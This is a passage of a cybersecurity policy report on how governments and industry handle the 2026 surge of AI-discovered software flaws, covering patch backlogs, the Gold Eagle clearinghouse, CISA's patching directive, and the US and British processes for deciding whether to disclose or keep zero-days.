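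Finders usually notify such companies confidentially under an embargo so that everyone has a fix ready on publication day. Embargoes on serious flaws in PHP and Java both broke in the autumn of 2026. Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit the PHP flaws on 17 October, four days before the patch, according to Hacktron's *PHP2Shell & October's critical CVEs, two weeks on*. Researchers later reported that attackers had taken over 24 Palo Alto Networks firewalls, whose management pages run on PHP. When the Java flaw leaked in November, Oracle and the OpenJDK project released fixes the same day. A leak does limited harm to a developer whose fix is ready, but companies that build the software into their own products lose time to prepare.

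Installing fixes is the best-measured step, and it has become slower. CISA keeps a catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used, and Aspen Digital reports that the median time to resolve one fully has risen from 32 days to 43. If half of all systems take that long to update, this change alone doubles the share left unprotected after a 150-day head start in the earlier model, from 6% to 12%. Plex, which makes software for streaming home video, fixed four flaws in early August. CISA added them to the catalogue on 20 October, and Plex confirmed that attackers were using them to install cryptocurrency miners. The Java flaw is even harder to remove. Hackaday explains that it is in Java itself rather than an add-on library, so scanners that list a program's components miss it, and owners have to replace every copy of Java they run.

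Attackers need much less time. The security firm Mandiant found in March that attackers exploited flaws an average of seven days before patches came out. Aspen Digital cites a public dashboard on which the mean gap between disclosure and exploitation is under a day. Both averages can cover only exploited flaws, which are a small minority.

### Microsoft's backlog

Large companies also have backlogs of unpatched flaws. Techdirt's *Vulnerabilities* carries a story by reporters from ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, who viewed a recording of a meeting at Microsoft in mid-May. Mythos Preview had found 90 critical and 141 important flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's widely used document-sharing software, in April, and it found more in the first half of May. A manager said engineers were in "a mad dash" to close the gap between finding flaws and fixing them. The model had found hundreds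 of critical or important flaws across products such as Teams and Microsoft 365, and most were still unpatched.

The managers treated 31 May as the day when the rest of the world would catch up. That was probably too early, since the first open-weight model to come close to Mythos in a published comparison arrived in late August. But the plan would still have used most of the extra time. The SharePoint team was to fix the critical flaws first, turn to the important ones in August, and then start on roughly 300 moderate ones. The documents did not mention low-severity flaws.

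Defenders normally fix the worst flaws first, but this assumes that the lowest-ranked ones are harmless. Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer at the NSA who now advises Anthropic, warned that an attacker can combine four low-severity flaws into a serious attack, and Mythos can build such chains itself. Microsoft replied that it has long considered chaining when it assesses flaws, but declined to say how many it had patched since the meeting.

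Hackaday reports that Microsoft shipped nearly 1,000 fixes in September, about ten times a normal month, and more than 1,400 in October, which took the year's total past 4,000. Microsoft attributes the volume to bug hunting with language models. The figures suggest that a rich company can write fixes much faster than before. But its customers' administrators, whose numbers have not grown tenfold, then have to test and install them.

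Only one of the October fixes was for a flaw that attackers were already using. By late October, just 26 Microsoft flaws had entered CISA's catalogue that year, according to the security firm Fortra. These low numbers are the best evidence for the value of ranking flaws. Suppose an administrator can deal with 100 flaws out of 1,400, and attackers will go on to use nine of them. Picking 100 at random would cover fewer than one of the nine on average, while perfect ranking would cover all nine. Real ranking falls well short of that because CISA's catalogue records attacks that have already happened, so an administrator has to guess which flaws attackers will use next.

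A backlog also affects how much harm an exclusive period does. Holding back a moderate flaw for 30 days does little harm if the maintainer would not have reached it for three months anyway, but if the maintainer would have fixed it at once, the public waits an extra 30 days for the repair. An agency that wants to use its early access responsibly therefore has to rank its findings quickly and pass on the worst immediately.

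### Gold Eagle and VINCE

The US government is responding to the large number of reports with a clearinghouse, a central service that collects findings from many sources, checks them and passes them to people who can act. Section 2(d) of Executive Order 14409 required the Treasury to form one in voluntary collaboration with AI companies and infrastructure operators, and to consult the NSA and CISA, among others. The clearinghouse was to coordinate scanning so that organisations did not repeat one another's work, find and confirm flaws itself, and set priorities for repairing them and distributing patches. On 14 July 2026 the White House announced it as Gold Eagle and said it was already taking in vulnerabilities.

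The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* reported that the Treasury houses Gold Eagle, with support from the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security and CISA. The administration did not say at first which agency would run it day to day, but a later legal commentary on Mondaq names the Treasury, CISA and the Pentagon as its managers. The Treasury leads partly because large banks were among the first companies to use Mythos. *White House Unveils Gold Eagle Cybersecurity Initiative* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the White House said it had built the system with existing federal authorities and resources.

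Published accounts disagree about the route a report takes. In July, Mondaq's *Gold Eagle AI-Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight* said reports enter through an older platform, VINCE, and then move to Gold Eagle. CISA, which is one of the operators and so probably the better source, described the reverse in August. In its account, summarised by ExecutiveGov, Gold Eagle takes in AI-generated reports in bulk, checks them and removes duplicates. Reports that meet the requirements for coordinated disclosure then become cases in VINCE. Traditional reports still go directly to VINCE.

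VINCE (Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment) is a website where finders, software makers and coordinators can discuss a flaw. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has coordinated disclosures since 1988 and moved the work from email to VINCE in 2020, according to the law firm K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026). A finder fills in a form, in some cases anonymously, and receives a tracking number by email. The report stays "pending" while coordinators ask any questions and decide whether to accept it, according to CERT/CC's *Case Handling*. The software's makers can then join the case and work on a fix.

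Gold Eagle has no power over those makers. Companies choose whether to submit flaws, and SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) describes a coordination mechanism that does not direct anyone to fix them. It is also unclear how much repair work Gold Eagle does itself. At the launch, a senior official said a team of industry and government engineers was working to rank and fix flaws, but CISA's description a month later covers taking in reports, validating them and removing duplicates, all of which come before writing a fix.

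### Whether better sorting would help

Jacob Krell of the consultancy Suzu Labs told Infosecurity Magazine's *US Launches Gold Eagle to Coordinate AI-Driven Vulnerability Management* that the programme "risks optimizing the wrong bottleneck". He said that security teams already had more repairs than they could finish, and that coordination does not provide more engineers or more time when operators can take systems offline. The open-source backlog supports him. Knowing which flaw is the worst helps a volunteer with forty real flaws to fix, but it does not reduce the number.

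Others doubt that Gold Eagle can even do the sorting well. Katie Moussouris, who runs the disclosure consultancy Luta Security, told Cybersecurity Dive in August that coordinating scans works only for those who take part, and that researchers around the world will keep scanning whatever they like. She also said CERT/CC lacks the funding for enough analysts, so reports could wait weeks or months. Dan Lorenc, chief executive of the software security firm Chainguard, thought the validation problem was somewhat outdated because models had become good enough at separating real flaws from false ones. Alex Stamos of Corridor, which sells AI security for code, saw no need for the government to step in. He said that if it wanted to help, it should restaff CISA, the agency Congress had already given the job.

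Gunter Ollmann of the testing company Cobalt defended the clearinghouse, arguing that finding flaws has not been the hard part for some time. He said most programmes fail at working out which flaws attackers could really exploit and getting the fix to the right owner. Moussouris agreed that a well-run clearinghouse could be valuable if it validated findings, removed duplicates and sent fixes to everyone affected. Lorenc wanted the government to tell people about a flaw and what to do about it.

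The two sides have different defenders in mind. A water company that can install only a few patches a month would gain a lot from a reliable list of the few that matter, especially if the list came with advice on protecting equipment the company cannot patch. An unpaid maintainer needs someone to share the work. Gold Eagle, as CISA described it, should therefore help operators more than maintainers. Public money for engineers would help open-source software more than a better list or an agency's early access to a model.

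Collecting unpatched flaws in one place is also dangerous. Moussouris pointed out that an attacker who broke into VINCE would not have to hack each of more than a thousand projects separately. The broken embargoes of the autumn show how easily such information escapes even without a break-in. At the launch, Gold Eagle's administrators were still building a system to share flaws without leaks. By the end of July the government had not published its confidentiality rules, so submitters could not tell whether, for instance, an intelligence agency might keep a flaw to use in attacks.

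Moussouris advised the Treasury to record a baseline so that people could later see whether the programme had helped. By the beginning of December, no public figures had appeared on how many reports Gold Eagle had received, how many duplicates it had removed or how many patches had followed. Its usefulness is therefore unproven, though this does not show that it has failed.

### Legal protection for companies that share

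A company that tells the government about an unpatched flaw may worry about lawsuits, regulators and competitors. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 reduces those risks for companies that meet its conditions. It protects them from liability for sharing information on cyber threats, exempts that information from public records requests and prevents the sharing from counting as an antitrust violation. The senior official at the launch said that without the law Gold Eagle would be "fundamentally challenged".

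The protections were due to end on 30 September 2026. Congress extended them only until 11 December, in a temporary spending bill, according to Defense One's *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (2026). Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, insists that any long renewal include a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). The House put an extension to 2035 in its annual defence bill, and 35 business associations asked Congress to keep it there, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. The Senate had not started to debate its own version of the bill by early November.

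On 30 November CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown* described another temporary spending bill as apparently inevitable, though the parties had not agreed on one. Congress could use that bill to extend the sharing law again. At the start of December the law's protections were still in force but were due to expire in less than two weeks. They had already lapsed for short periods since September 2025, so a company deciding whether to build Gold Eagle into its procedures has to consider that they could lapse again.

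A long renewal would leave other gaps. K&L Gates warns companies not to assume that reporting a flaw through a university's platform counts as sharing it with the federal government. In GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring 'Machine Speed' to Cyber Defense*, Shane Barney, a former security chief at a federal agency, said companies could hesitate to report flaws that have no fix yet until they know what protection they would get. Independent researchers depend on a Justice Department policy of not prosecuting good-faith security research. Any administration can change that policy, and it does not prevent private lawsuits.

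### Private repair coalitions

Several industry groups started similar work in 2026. The Linux Foundation created Akrites, Chainguard created Athena, and IBM and Red Hat launched Lightwell. Most such projects leave out the US government, and Aspen Digital notes that most also give open-source maintainers no say in how they are run.

Athena has published the most about itself. The Hacker News' *The Flood is Coming And The Pipes Were Already Full* (2026) carries a September status report by Chainguard. Since June, Athena had taken in more than 40,000 findings from over 500 projects and produced more than 2,000 patches. Of the findings, 42% were critical or high severity. Athena had not yet begun to disclose them, and planned a first batch of about fifty for 28 September.

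Chainguard says that responsible disclosure at this scale is the bottleneck and that generating fixes never was. This seems to contradict the maintainers who asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not design fixes fast enough. The likely explanation is that a model can easily draft a patch, but a person who knows the project still has to check, accept and release it. A government that paid for two thousand more drafts would not help that person. Chainguard's figures are self-reported, and it has a commercial interest in the problem.

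This difficulty does not arise with the first fifty flaws because the projects had already fixed them in their current versions, sometimes years ago, without announcing it. Many organisations still run the old versions, and their scanners do not detect the flaws because nobody published a notice. Maintainers usually refuse to fix versions they no longer support and tell users to upgrade. For people who cannot upgrade yet, Athena publishes a small patch and a notice listing the affected versions.

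Athena sends its most dangerous findings to Akrites, which handles them under embargo. Outsiders can therefore see Athena's least urgent work but not how quickly the two groups get the worst flaws fixed.

These groups and Gold Eagle could complement one another. Chainguard has engineers who write patches, while the government knows more about attackers and can reach the operators of power grids and hospitals. Chainguard sees Gold Eagle's main job as deciding who hears about a flaw first and whether slow-moving operators get a head start. Such a head start would be a form of first notice, which does not require officials to have first use of an AI model. But including Gold Eagle in an embargo increases the number of people who could leak the flaw, and neither Gold Eagle nor the private groups can make anyone install a patch.

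### Directive 26-04 and the three-day deadline

The federal government can order patching on its own civilian networks. CISA issues binding operational directives, which federal civilian agencies must obey by law, and on 10 June 2026 it published CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026). The directive gives the spread of AI among attackers as one reason for urgency. It sets the deadline for each flaw by four questions:

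- Can the public reach the affected machine over the internet?
- Is the flaw in CISA's catalogue of those that attackers have used?
- Could an attacker automate every step of an attack?
- Would a successful attacker gain total control of the machine, or only partial control?

CISA publishes the answers to the last three, so an agency mainly has to know which of its machines are exposed. Each question has two possible answers, which produces what Tenable, a company that sells vulnerability scanners, describes as a 16-tier matrix. According to VPN Central's *CISA Requires Federal Agencies to Patch Highest-Risk Vulnerabilities*, the combination of answers determines whether an agency has three, 14 or 60 days to act or can wait for its next scheduled upgrade. When the deadline is three days, the agency must also check whether an attacker got in before the patch.

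Directive 26-04 uses the same kind of ranking that Gold Eagle's defenders want and makes it legally binding. It also lets agencies delay fixing low-risk flaws, which frees staff for urgent ones. The three-day deadline is much shorter than the 43-day median for flaws in the catalogue, but a model can build an exploit from a patch in one day.

It is too early to tell whether agencies will comply. OffSeq's *CISA tells govt agencies to patch critical exploited flaws in 3 days* says they have 180 days to adopt the new deadlines, which takes them to 7 December 2026. SecurityWeek notes that the earlier directive on exploited flaws did not penalise agencies that missed its deadlines, and Krell says that agencies are missing them. Britain has reported much faster repair with the help of its central monitoring service.

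The directive covers only part of the government. It exempts national security systems and some Pentagon and intelligence agency systems, and CISA can only encourage states, hospitals and companies to follow it. It affects some suppliers indirectly. CISA told agencies to review their contracts with firms that run federal systems, according to *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026). FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for federal use, requires providers to adopt matching rules by 7 December. The directive does not require software makers to write patches, so when no patch exists, an agency has to protect the machine in some other way or disconnect it.

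## Whether governments would disclose the flaws or keep them

CISA can order a federal agency to install a patch within three days, but nobody writes a patch for a flaw that the government has found and kept secret. Some of the agencies best equipped to find flaws also break into foreign networks, which is easier when flaws stay unpatched. If such an agency gets a powerful model first, it might find a serious flaw in a common operating system, tell nobody outside the government, and leave every user exposed to anyone else who finds it.

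### Why an agency might keep what it finds

People who have worked on American cyber policy assume that a government might keep the flaws it finds. In ChinaTalk's *Mythos and National Power*, an interview about Mythos Preview, the former White House adviser Ben Buchanan, who now advises Anthropic, said a state with such a model would probably want to use it for spying or for gaining quiet access to networks it might need later, and that the model would almost by definition find flaws nobody else knew about. Michael Sulmeyer, who ran cyber policy at the Pentagon, added that "it's pretty open season" when only the attacker has the tool and defenders know nothing.

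Cyber Command, the part of the American military that fights in computer networks, got its first dedicated AI budget in 2026. Its first AI officer is responsible for bringing AI into both offensive and defensive operations, according to Axios (2026). *America's Next Top (Cyber) Model* (Uren, 2026) argues that Cyber Command and the NSA need models from every American developer because nobody can tell which company will lead next.

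This evidence shows that if the NSA got a new model a month before others, it would have reason both to disclose the flaws it found so they could be fixed and to keep them for attacks. The evidence doesn't show that agencies keep most of what they find. The objection is much weaker for a benefits ministry that searches its own code, since a ministry has no use for a secret exploit.

### The American equities process

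Governments that both defend and attack need a way to decide whether to disclose a flaw or keep it. The United States has had a formal procedure since 2010, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in which "equities" are the interests that different agencies have in a flaw. The NSA did not always want secrecy. Healey and Daniel (2026) recall in *After the Flood* that the agency's own hackers wanted to tell software makers about some flaws because those flaws were so dangerous.

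The White House set out the public version of the rules in a November 2017 charter, *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government*. The default is to disclose a flaw unless the government has a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using it for intelligence, law enforcement or national security. An Equities Review Board decides whether to disclose. Its members come from the White House budget office, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, the CIA and the departments of the Treasury, State, Justice, Homeland Security, Energy, Defense and Commerce. The NSA and Cyber Command take part through the Defense Department, and the FBI through the Justice Department. A National Security Council official directs the process, and the NSA provides its secretariat.

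A flaw goes through these steps:

1. An agency that learns of a flaw which is new and not publicly known sends it to the secretariat, with a recommendation to disclose it or keep it.
2. The secretariat notifies the other agencies within one business day. They have five business days to claim an interest and to agree or object.
3. If somebody objects, experts from the agencies involved have seven business days to reach agreement.
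4. If they fail, the board takes up the case. It meets monthly and can settle a disagreement by majority vote. An agency that loses has five business days to contest the result, which sends it to the National Security Council.
5. If the decision is to disclose, the government tells the software's maker, within seven business days where possible. If the decision is to keep the flaw, the board looks at it again every year.

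Even when a government decides to disclose a flaw, reaching that decision can take weeks. The deadlines for a disputed flaw add up to 25 business days, and waiting for a monthly meeting can bring the total to about nine weeks, even if no one appeals. In the earlier model of a 150-day head start, telling the maintainer 65 days later cuts the share of systems protected in time from 95% to 78%.

The board weighs the defensive benefits of disclosing a flaw against its usefulness for intelligence, law enforcement and military operations, and also considers relations with companies and foreign partners. Members ask how widely people use the product, how much harm an attacker could do, whether others are likely to find the flaw, and whether the maker would fix it and users would install the fix. They also ask how much the flaw would help an operation and whether another method would work. The board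 can instead choose a middle course, such as telling selected organisations how to protect themselves without revealing the flaw.

The charter exempts from review flaws covered by agreements with foreign or private partners and those tied to sensitive operations. Agencies must report these to the board's chair, but a classified annex holds the details. An agency can avoid a decision about disclosure by buying the use of an exploit without learning how it works. In 2016, the FBI paid an outside party for a way into the iPhone of a dead attacker in San Bernardino, California, and then said it could not submit the flaw for review because it had not bought the technical details.

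### What the published figures leave out

A 2019 law requires the Director of National Intelligence to report every year on the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP). The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* reports that the government disclosed 39 flaws in the 2023 fiscal year. Twenty-nine were new submissions. The other ten came from earlier years and the board had reconsidered them, so the government had held at least ten flaws for some time before disclosing them.

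Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* noted that these were the first specific numbers the government had revealed, and that they left out how many flaws it kept. Without that number, outsiders can't tell whether the 39 were nearly all of the flaws or a small part. The article said agencies would probably keep more under the Trump administration, which had promised more government hacking.

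The report also does not give the number of the 39 flaws that had been patched, because the intelligence agencies do not collect that information. This is a strange gap in a process whose stated priority is the public's security. If a maker is told about a flaw and does not fix it, users are as exposed as they would be if the government had kept the flaw secret.

Older statements are only weak evidence of whether governments would disclose flaws found with AI. In 2015 the NSA said it had historically disclosed more than 91% of the flaws that went through its internal review and affected products made or used in the United States. That percentage counts a minor bug the same as a way into every Windows computer, so an agency could report a high rate while keeping its most valuable flaws. In 2016 Healey, then at Columbia University, estimated that the US government held dozens of zero-days and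 was adding fewer than ten a year. If he was right, the stock was small before AI models could search for flaws, but his estimate doesn't indicate how large it would become with them.

### The British process

Britain makes the decision mainly within GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency to which the NCSC belongs. GCHQ published an outline of its process in 2018. A panel of technical experts from the intelligence agencies, including the NCSC, considers each flaw first. If the panel does not agree to release it, the case goes to an Equity Board, with members from other departments and usually an NCSC chair. An oversight committee under the NCSC's chief executive sits above both, and the hardest cases can reach the Foreign Secretary. As in the United States, the starting assumption is disclosure, and officials review each decision to keep a flaw at least once a year.

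GCHQ exempts flaws that an allied government has already put through a similar process, flaws in products whose makers no longer support them, and products that are insecure by design. The exemption for unsupported products matters for AI searches, which turn up many flaws in old software. There may be nobody willing to write a patch for such a product, but its users could still isolate it if they knew about the flaw.

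Defenders have a stronger position in Britain than in the United States, because their organisation chairs the bodies that decide. In Washington, the NSA administers the process and civilian departments have to argue their case from outside. But Britain's defenders and spies both belong to GCHQ. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner, who is independent of GCHQ, reviews how the agency applies the process. Neither government publishes the number of flaws it keeps.

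### EternalBlue

The best-known case of this decision going wrong involved a flaw in the part of Windows that shares files and printers over a network. The NSA built an exploit for it called EternalBlue, which let an attacker run code on a machine without a password or any action by the user. Former officials told *The Washington Post* in 2017 that the agency had used EternalBlue for more than five years, and that some staff had thought it dangerous enough to discuss telling Microsoft about the flaw.

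In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began advertising stolen NSA tools. One of them, EternalBlue, exploited a flaw that Microsoft patched on 14 March 2017, reportedly after a warning from the agency. The group published the tool a month later. On 12 May the WannaCry worm used it to spread, encrypting files and demanding ransom. WannaCry hit more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted roughly a third of the hospital trusts in England. The American and British governments blamed North Korea. On 27 June the Russian military used the same exploit in NotPetya, an attack on Ukraine that spread to companies around the world. The White House estimated NotPetya's damage at about $10 billion.

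These attacks changed policy. Dark Reading's *White House Releases New Charter for Using, Disclosing Security Vulnerabilities* (2017) presented the charter as a response to demands for transparency after the leak of the NSA's tools. The Washington Times (2017) also linked it to concern about hoarding.

Thieves stole a working exploit, so the damage could have happened even if nobody else had ever found the flaw. An agency that keeps a flaw has to consider the chance of losing it as well as the chance of somebody else finding it, and a single theft can release the whole stock at once. Gold Eagle's store of reports carries the same risk, and the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2026) wants strict access controls and continuous monitoring for it.

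Still, secrecy did not cause all the damage. WannaCry struck 59 days after Microsoft released the patch, and the machines it infected had not been updated. NotPetya also spread with stolen passwords, which let it reach patched computers. If the NSA had told Microsoft about the flaw years earlier, updates and routine replacement would have protected far more machines, but organisations that never update would still have been vulnerable to anyone who studied the patch.

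### The case for keeping some flaws

Rob Joyce, who published the 2017 charter as White House cybersecurity coordinator, had earlier run the NSA's main hacking unit. According to the National Cryptologic Foundation's *Vulnerabilities in the Spotlight* (2017), he argued that the government might need to use some flaws against "extremely capable actors whose actions might otherwise go undiscovered and unchecked". If a hostile intelligence service encrypts its messages, exploiting a flaw may be the only way to learn what it is planning. On this view, disclosing every flaw would protect software but could cause the government to miss an attack.

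Police make a similar argument about encrypted phones. When investigators have a warrant but cannot read a phone, using an existing flaw against one suspect does less harm to everyone else than forcing the manufacturer to build a weakness into every phone. This is a good argument for letting police use flaws, but only if the alternative is a built-in weakness.

Deterrence is the least convincing of the usual reasons for keeping flaws secret, because a government cannot threaten an enemy with a specific flaw without prompting the enemy to fix it. A working exploit can still be an option in a crisis, and Sulmeyer said the job of an official like him was to bring options to senior decision-makers. Joyce himself told a conference in 2016 that attackers usually have easier ways into a network than zero-days, such as stolen passwords and known flaws that nobody has patched. If so, disclosing more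 zero-days would hinder the agencies less than they fear. Ordinary attackers use the easier ways too, so disclosure would also protect the public less than campaigners hope.

The case for secrecy is strongest for flaws that others are very unlikely to find or use. Inside the NSA, this idea was called "nobody but us". One example is a flaw in equipment that only a foreign military runs, because American users gain almost nothing from a patch. A flaw in Windows or Linux is different because the agency's own citizens rely on the same code, so the case for keeping it secret depends on nobody else finding it for as long as the agency wants to use it.

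### How often others find the same flaw

Two studies from 2017 give very different estimates of how often someone else finds the same flaw. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation, studied records of more than 200 exploits that a private group had collected between 2002 and 2016. It searched public sources for the underlying flaws and found that outsiders discovered and published about 5.7% of them in a year. *Taking Stock*, by Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris, used more than 4,300 reported flaws in Firefox, Chrome, Android and the cryptography library OpenSSL. It looked for cases in which separate people had reported the same flaw, and estimated that 15% to 20% of flaws are rediscovered in a year.

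The results differ partly because the studies looked at different kinds of flaws. RAND studied flaws that skilled specialists had selected because they made good exploits. Herr and his co-authors counted flaws in popular products, where many people search with the same tools and companies pay for reports. Both methods also miss cases. RAND's public sources don't include flaws that an attacker found and kept secret. In the second study, the maker normally fixes a flaw soon after the first report, which leaves less time for anyone else to report it. RAND's data are closer to what an intelligence agency keeps, while the other study is closer to what happens when many people search the same code at once, which cheap AI tools also make possible.

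If others find a fixed share q of the kept flaws every year, the share that nobody else knows after t years is

(1 − q)^t

Applied to both studies and to an assumed rate of 50% for a period of widespread AI search, the formula gives the following.

| Found by others each year | Unknown to others after 1 year | After 5 years | Years until others know half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% (RAND) | 94% | 75% | 11.8 |
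| 15% (Herr and co-authors, low) | 85% | 44% | 4.3 |
| 20% (Herr and co-authors, high) | 80% | 33% | 3.1 |
| 50% (assumed) | 50% | 3% | 1.0 |

A low rediscovery rate for each flaw can still mean a high risk for a collection. If an agency holds 20 flaws, then even at RAND's rate there is a 69% chance that somebody else will find at least one within a year.

The constant rate is a simplification. At 5.7% a year, a flaw would stay secret for 17 years on average. But the average useful life of an exploit in the RAND study was 6.9 years, a figure that a commentary from RUSI, a British defence think tank, cites as the historical norm. So either the rate changed as flaws aged or many exploits stopped working for other reasons, such as developers rewriting the code.

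Rescorla's argument against fixing flaws, described earlier, also depends on the rediscovery rate. In that example, disclosure reduced the expected damage only if the probability that an attacker would otherwise find the flaw was above 83%. Even if every rediscoverer were an attacker, that probability would take about 30 years to reach 83% at RAND's rate, but about two and a half years at a rate of 50% a year. If the rate really has risen that far, someone who accepted Rescorla's reasoning in 2005 could favour disclosure now for the same reasons.

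A higher rediscovery rate also makes keeping a flaw less useful, because the agency can expect to lose it sooner. At 50% a year, the average flaw stays secret for less than a year and a half. Replacing it also takes less work if a model can find another in hours. An abundance of flaws would make disclosure pointless only if attackers and the agency find different ones, so that attackers could switch to another flaw after each disclosure. In that case rediscovery is rare and the old argument for secrecy still holds.

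### Whether AI has raised the rate

The evidence so far points towards more rediscovery but does not show how much more. Much more searching is going on. Google's threat researchers reported in September that vulnerability disclosures had doubled between January and July 2026, according to IT Brew's *How cybersecurity pros can handle a tide of AI-discovered vulnerabilities*. Any old flaw reported in widely used software could be one that an agency was keeping. Models have also found flaws that people had missed for 16 and 27 years, and such long survival makes a flaw attractive to keep.

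The ability to find vulnerabilities with AI is spreading beyond the developers' chosen partners. A researcher has used Kimi K3, an open-weight model, to discover new vulnerabilities, according to Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions*. In May, Google's researchers said with high confidence that criminals had used an AI model to find and exploit a zero-day that bypassed two-factor authentication. According to testimony that the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published for a hearing on 4 June, attackers were probably already using other zero-days developed with AI.

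These cases show that more people can find unknown flaws, but not that they find the same ones. In Federal News Network's *The AI arms race everyone's ignoring* (2026), a member of the security company Xint said its team had reproduced several of Mythos's findings and then discovered 12 more zero-days in the same programs. The reproduction is weak evidence of independent rediscovery, because Anthropic had already announced the findings. The 12 extra flaws are more informative. Mythos had apparently missed them or left them unreported, which suggests that the overlap may be limited. Garrity's count of 18 flaws patched before Anthropic reported them is better evidence of overlap, but it cannot be converted into a yearly rate.

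The October attacks on PHP don't settle the matter either. Che's *Why the Cyberpocalypse Might Hit China Harder* uses them to argue that zero-days, once scarce, are becoming abundant, so that an educated AI user can find bugs that governments used to hoard. But details of the PHP flaws had leaked, and according to Hackaday, a researcher published a reconstruction before the patch existed, so the attackers may simply have used what others had revealed.

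Arghire (2026), in *Google Project Zero Sets Course for 30-Day Disclosure Deadline*, reports that Google's team of vulnerability researchers will shorten its deadline for publishing flaws to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028. The team could be doing this because it expects others to find the same flaws sooner, or only because it wants makers to patch faster.

An opinion article in The Cipher Brief (2026) claims that several of the flaws Mythos found were exploits that states had built over decades. It offers no proof, and outsiders could hardly obtain any. Its prediction is more plausible. It expects companies to use AI to find and patch flaws that intelligence agencies have been using, and the agencies, having lost access to their targets, to use AI to look for new ones. If that happens, the agencies would have a reason to keep the new flaws secret.

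The government could itself measure how often other people find the flaws it keeps. Gold Eagle receives flaws that others have found, and the NSA knows which flaws the government holds. An official with security clearance could compare the two lists every month and publish the percentage of kept flaws that others had also found, without naming any of them. If others found half the kept flaws within a year, the board would have very little reason to keep most of the rest.

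### Changing the process

Michael Daniel coordinated cybersecurity policy in the Obama White House. In September 2026 he and Healey argued in their Lawfare article that a flood of AI-discovered vulnerabilities means the United States must change how it keeps flaws for offensive operations and should move beyond the existing process.

The flood strains the existing process in two ways, the first of which is volume. The board's last published total was 39 disclosures in a year, whereas Gold Eagle is preparing for hundreds of thousands of cases, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Official*. Not all of those will be new or serious, and most will never need a decision about secrecy. But suppose an intelligence agency ran its own search and confirmed 6,000 flaws in a year, about as many as outside firms have confirmed for Anthropic. A board that met monthly would face 500 at each meeting. Officials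 could not debate each one, so the default for flaws they had not discussed would in practice become the rule. The public would benefit if that default were disclosure, but if agencies could hold flaws while they waited for a decision, the delay itself would keep those flaws secret.

The board would also have to review flaws more often if others found them faster. Yearly review makes sense when others find 5.7% of kept flaws in a year. If they found 50% a year, the board would have to review each flaw about once a month to keep the risk between reviews that low. A simpler arrangement would set an expiry date, after which the agency must disclose the flaw unless the board votes again to keep it. Agencies would object that some operations take years to prepare and that a deadline could force them to give up access just before they need it. The board could grant exceptions for such operations,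 but agencies would then have to justify each one repeatedly.

In an October interview with AFP, carried in Khaleej Times' *'Tech debt coming due'* (2026), Daniel said that attackers have historically exploited only five or six percent of vulnerabilities, and that he saw no sign of the share rising. Jay Gazlay of CISA went further that month, saying that most vulnerabilities can safely go without a patch. A defender of the present process could conclude that keeping a few flaws adds little to the danger. But an agency keeps a flaw because it makes a good exploit, so the average for all flaws is a poor guide to the danger of the ones it keeps.

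Others want smaller changes. The security company Rapid7 calls for updates to the equities process as part of a broader agenda that includes standard disclosures from AI developers about what their models can do. The article abstract posted in *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (Schneier on Security, 2026) treats the tension between attack and defence as a problem for several countries, and recommends a coordinated effort by governments, software makers and infrastructure operators. Any such effort would have to deal with the governments involved also spying on one another.

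### Flaws found for defence

The charter applies when the government "obtains knowledge" of a new flaw, whatever the reason for the search, so the same board reviews flaws found for offence and flaws found for defence. An agency that buys an exploit or builds one for an operation stands to lose what it spent if the flaw is disclosed, and the board must weigh that loss against the public's interest. When Congress funds a search so that maintainers can repair their software, keeping a flaw defeats the purpose of the funding. Maintainers and companies would also hesitate to help a programme that might turn their mistakes into weapons. A defensive programme therefore needs a stricter rule than a presumption of disclosure. It should report everything it finds to the maintainer, with no review of whether to keep it. This promise would be easier to believe if an agency with no offensive work ran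 the search.

Most flaws that companies' models find never enter the equities process. If Anthropic reports a flaw directly to a maintainer, the government has nothing to decide. ChinaTalk's notes call Project Glasswing an attempt to build a private-sector version of the process, but the two are only partly alike. Anthropic and the government's board both choose whom to tell and when, but the board also decides whether to tell the software's maker at all.

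It is less clear whether the charter covers flaws found during the 30 days of first use under Executive Order 14409. If NSA staff find a zero-day while they have a developer's unreleased model, the charter should apply, because the government has obtained knowledge of the flaw. But section 3 of the order subjects access to confidentiality and nondisclosure terms, and the charter exempts flaws covered by agreements with private partners. A carelessly drafted agreement to protect the developer's trade secrets could also keep a flaw in someone else's software from reaching the board. The framework is unpublished, so outsiders cannot check whether it allows this.

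Flaws sent to the Gold Eagle clearinghouse may also go unreviewed. The charter does not require the board to review flaws that come from security researchers or incident response and that officials intend to disclose quickly, which probably describes most of the clearinghouse's cases. The exemption is sensible, because a review would only delay the report to the maker. But the charter also treats a flaw as publicly known once the maker is aware of it, so the board then has no say over it. Thousands of reported flaws wait months for a patch, and during that time an agency with access to the reports could use the flaws against a target without ever having decided to keep them secret. The Pentagon, which helps manage the clearinghouse, includes the NSA and Cyber Command.

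A written promise that the government will use submitted flaws only for defence would close this gap. Federal agencies already make that promise to people who report flaws in the agencies' own websites, using a policy template from CISA.

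## Laws that require flaws to be reported to the state

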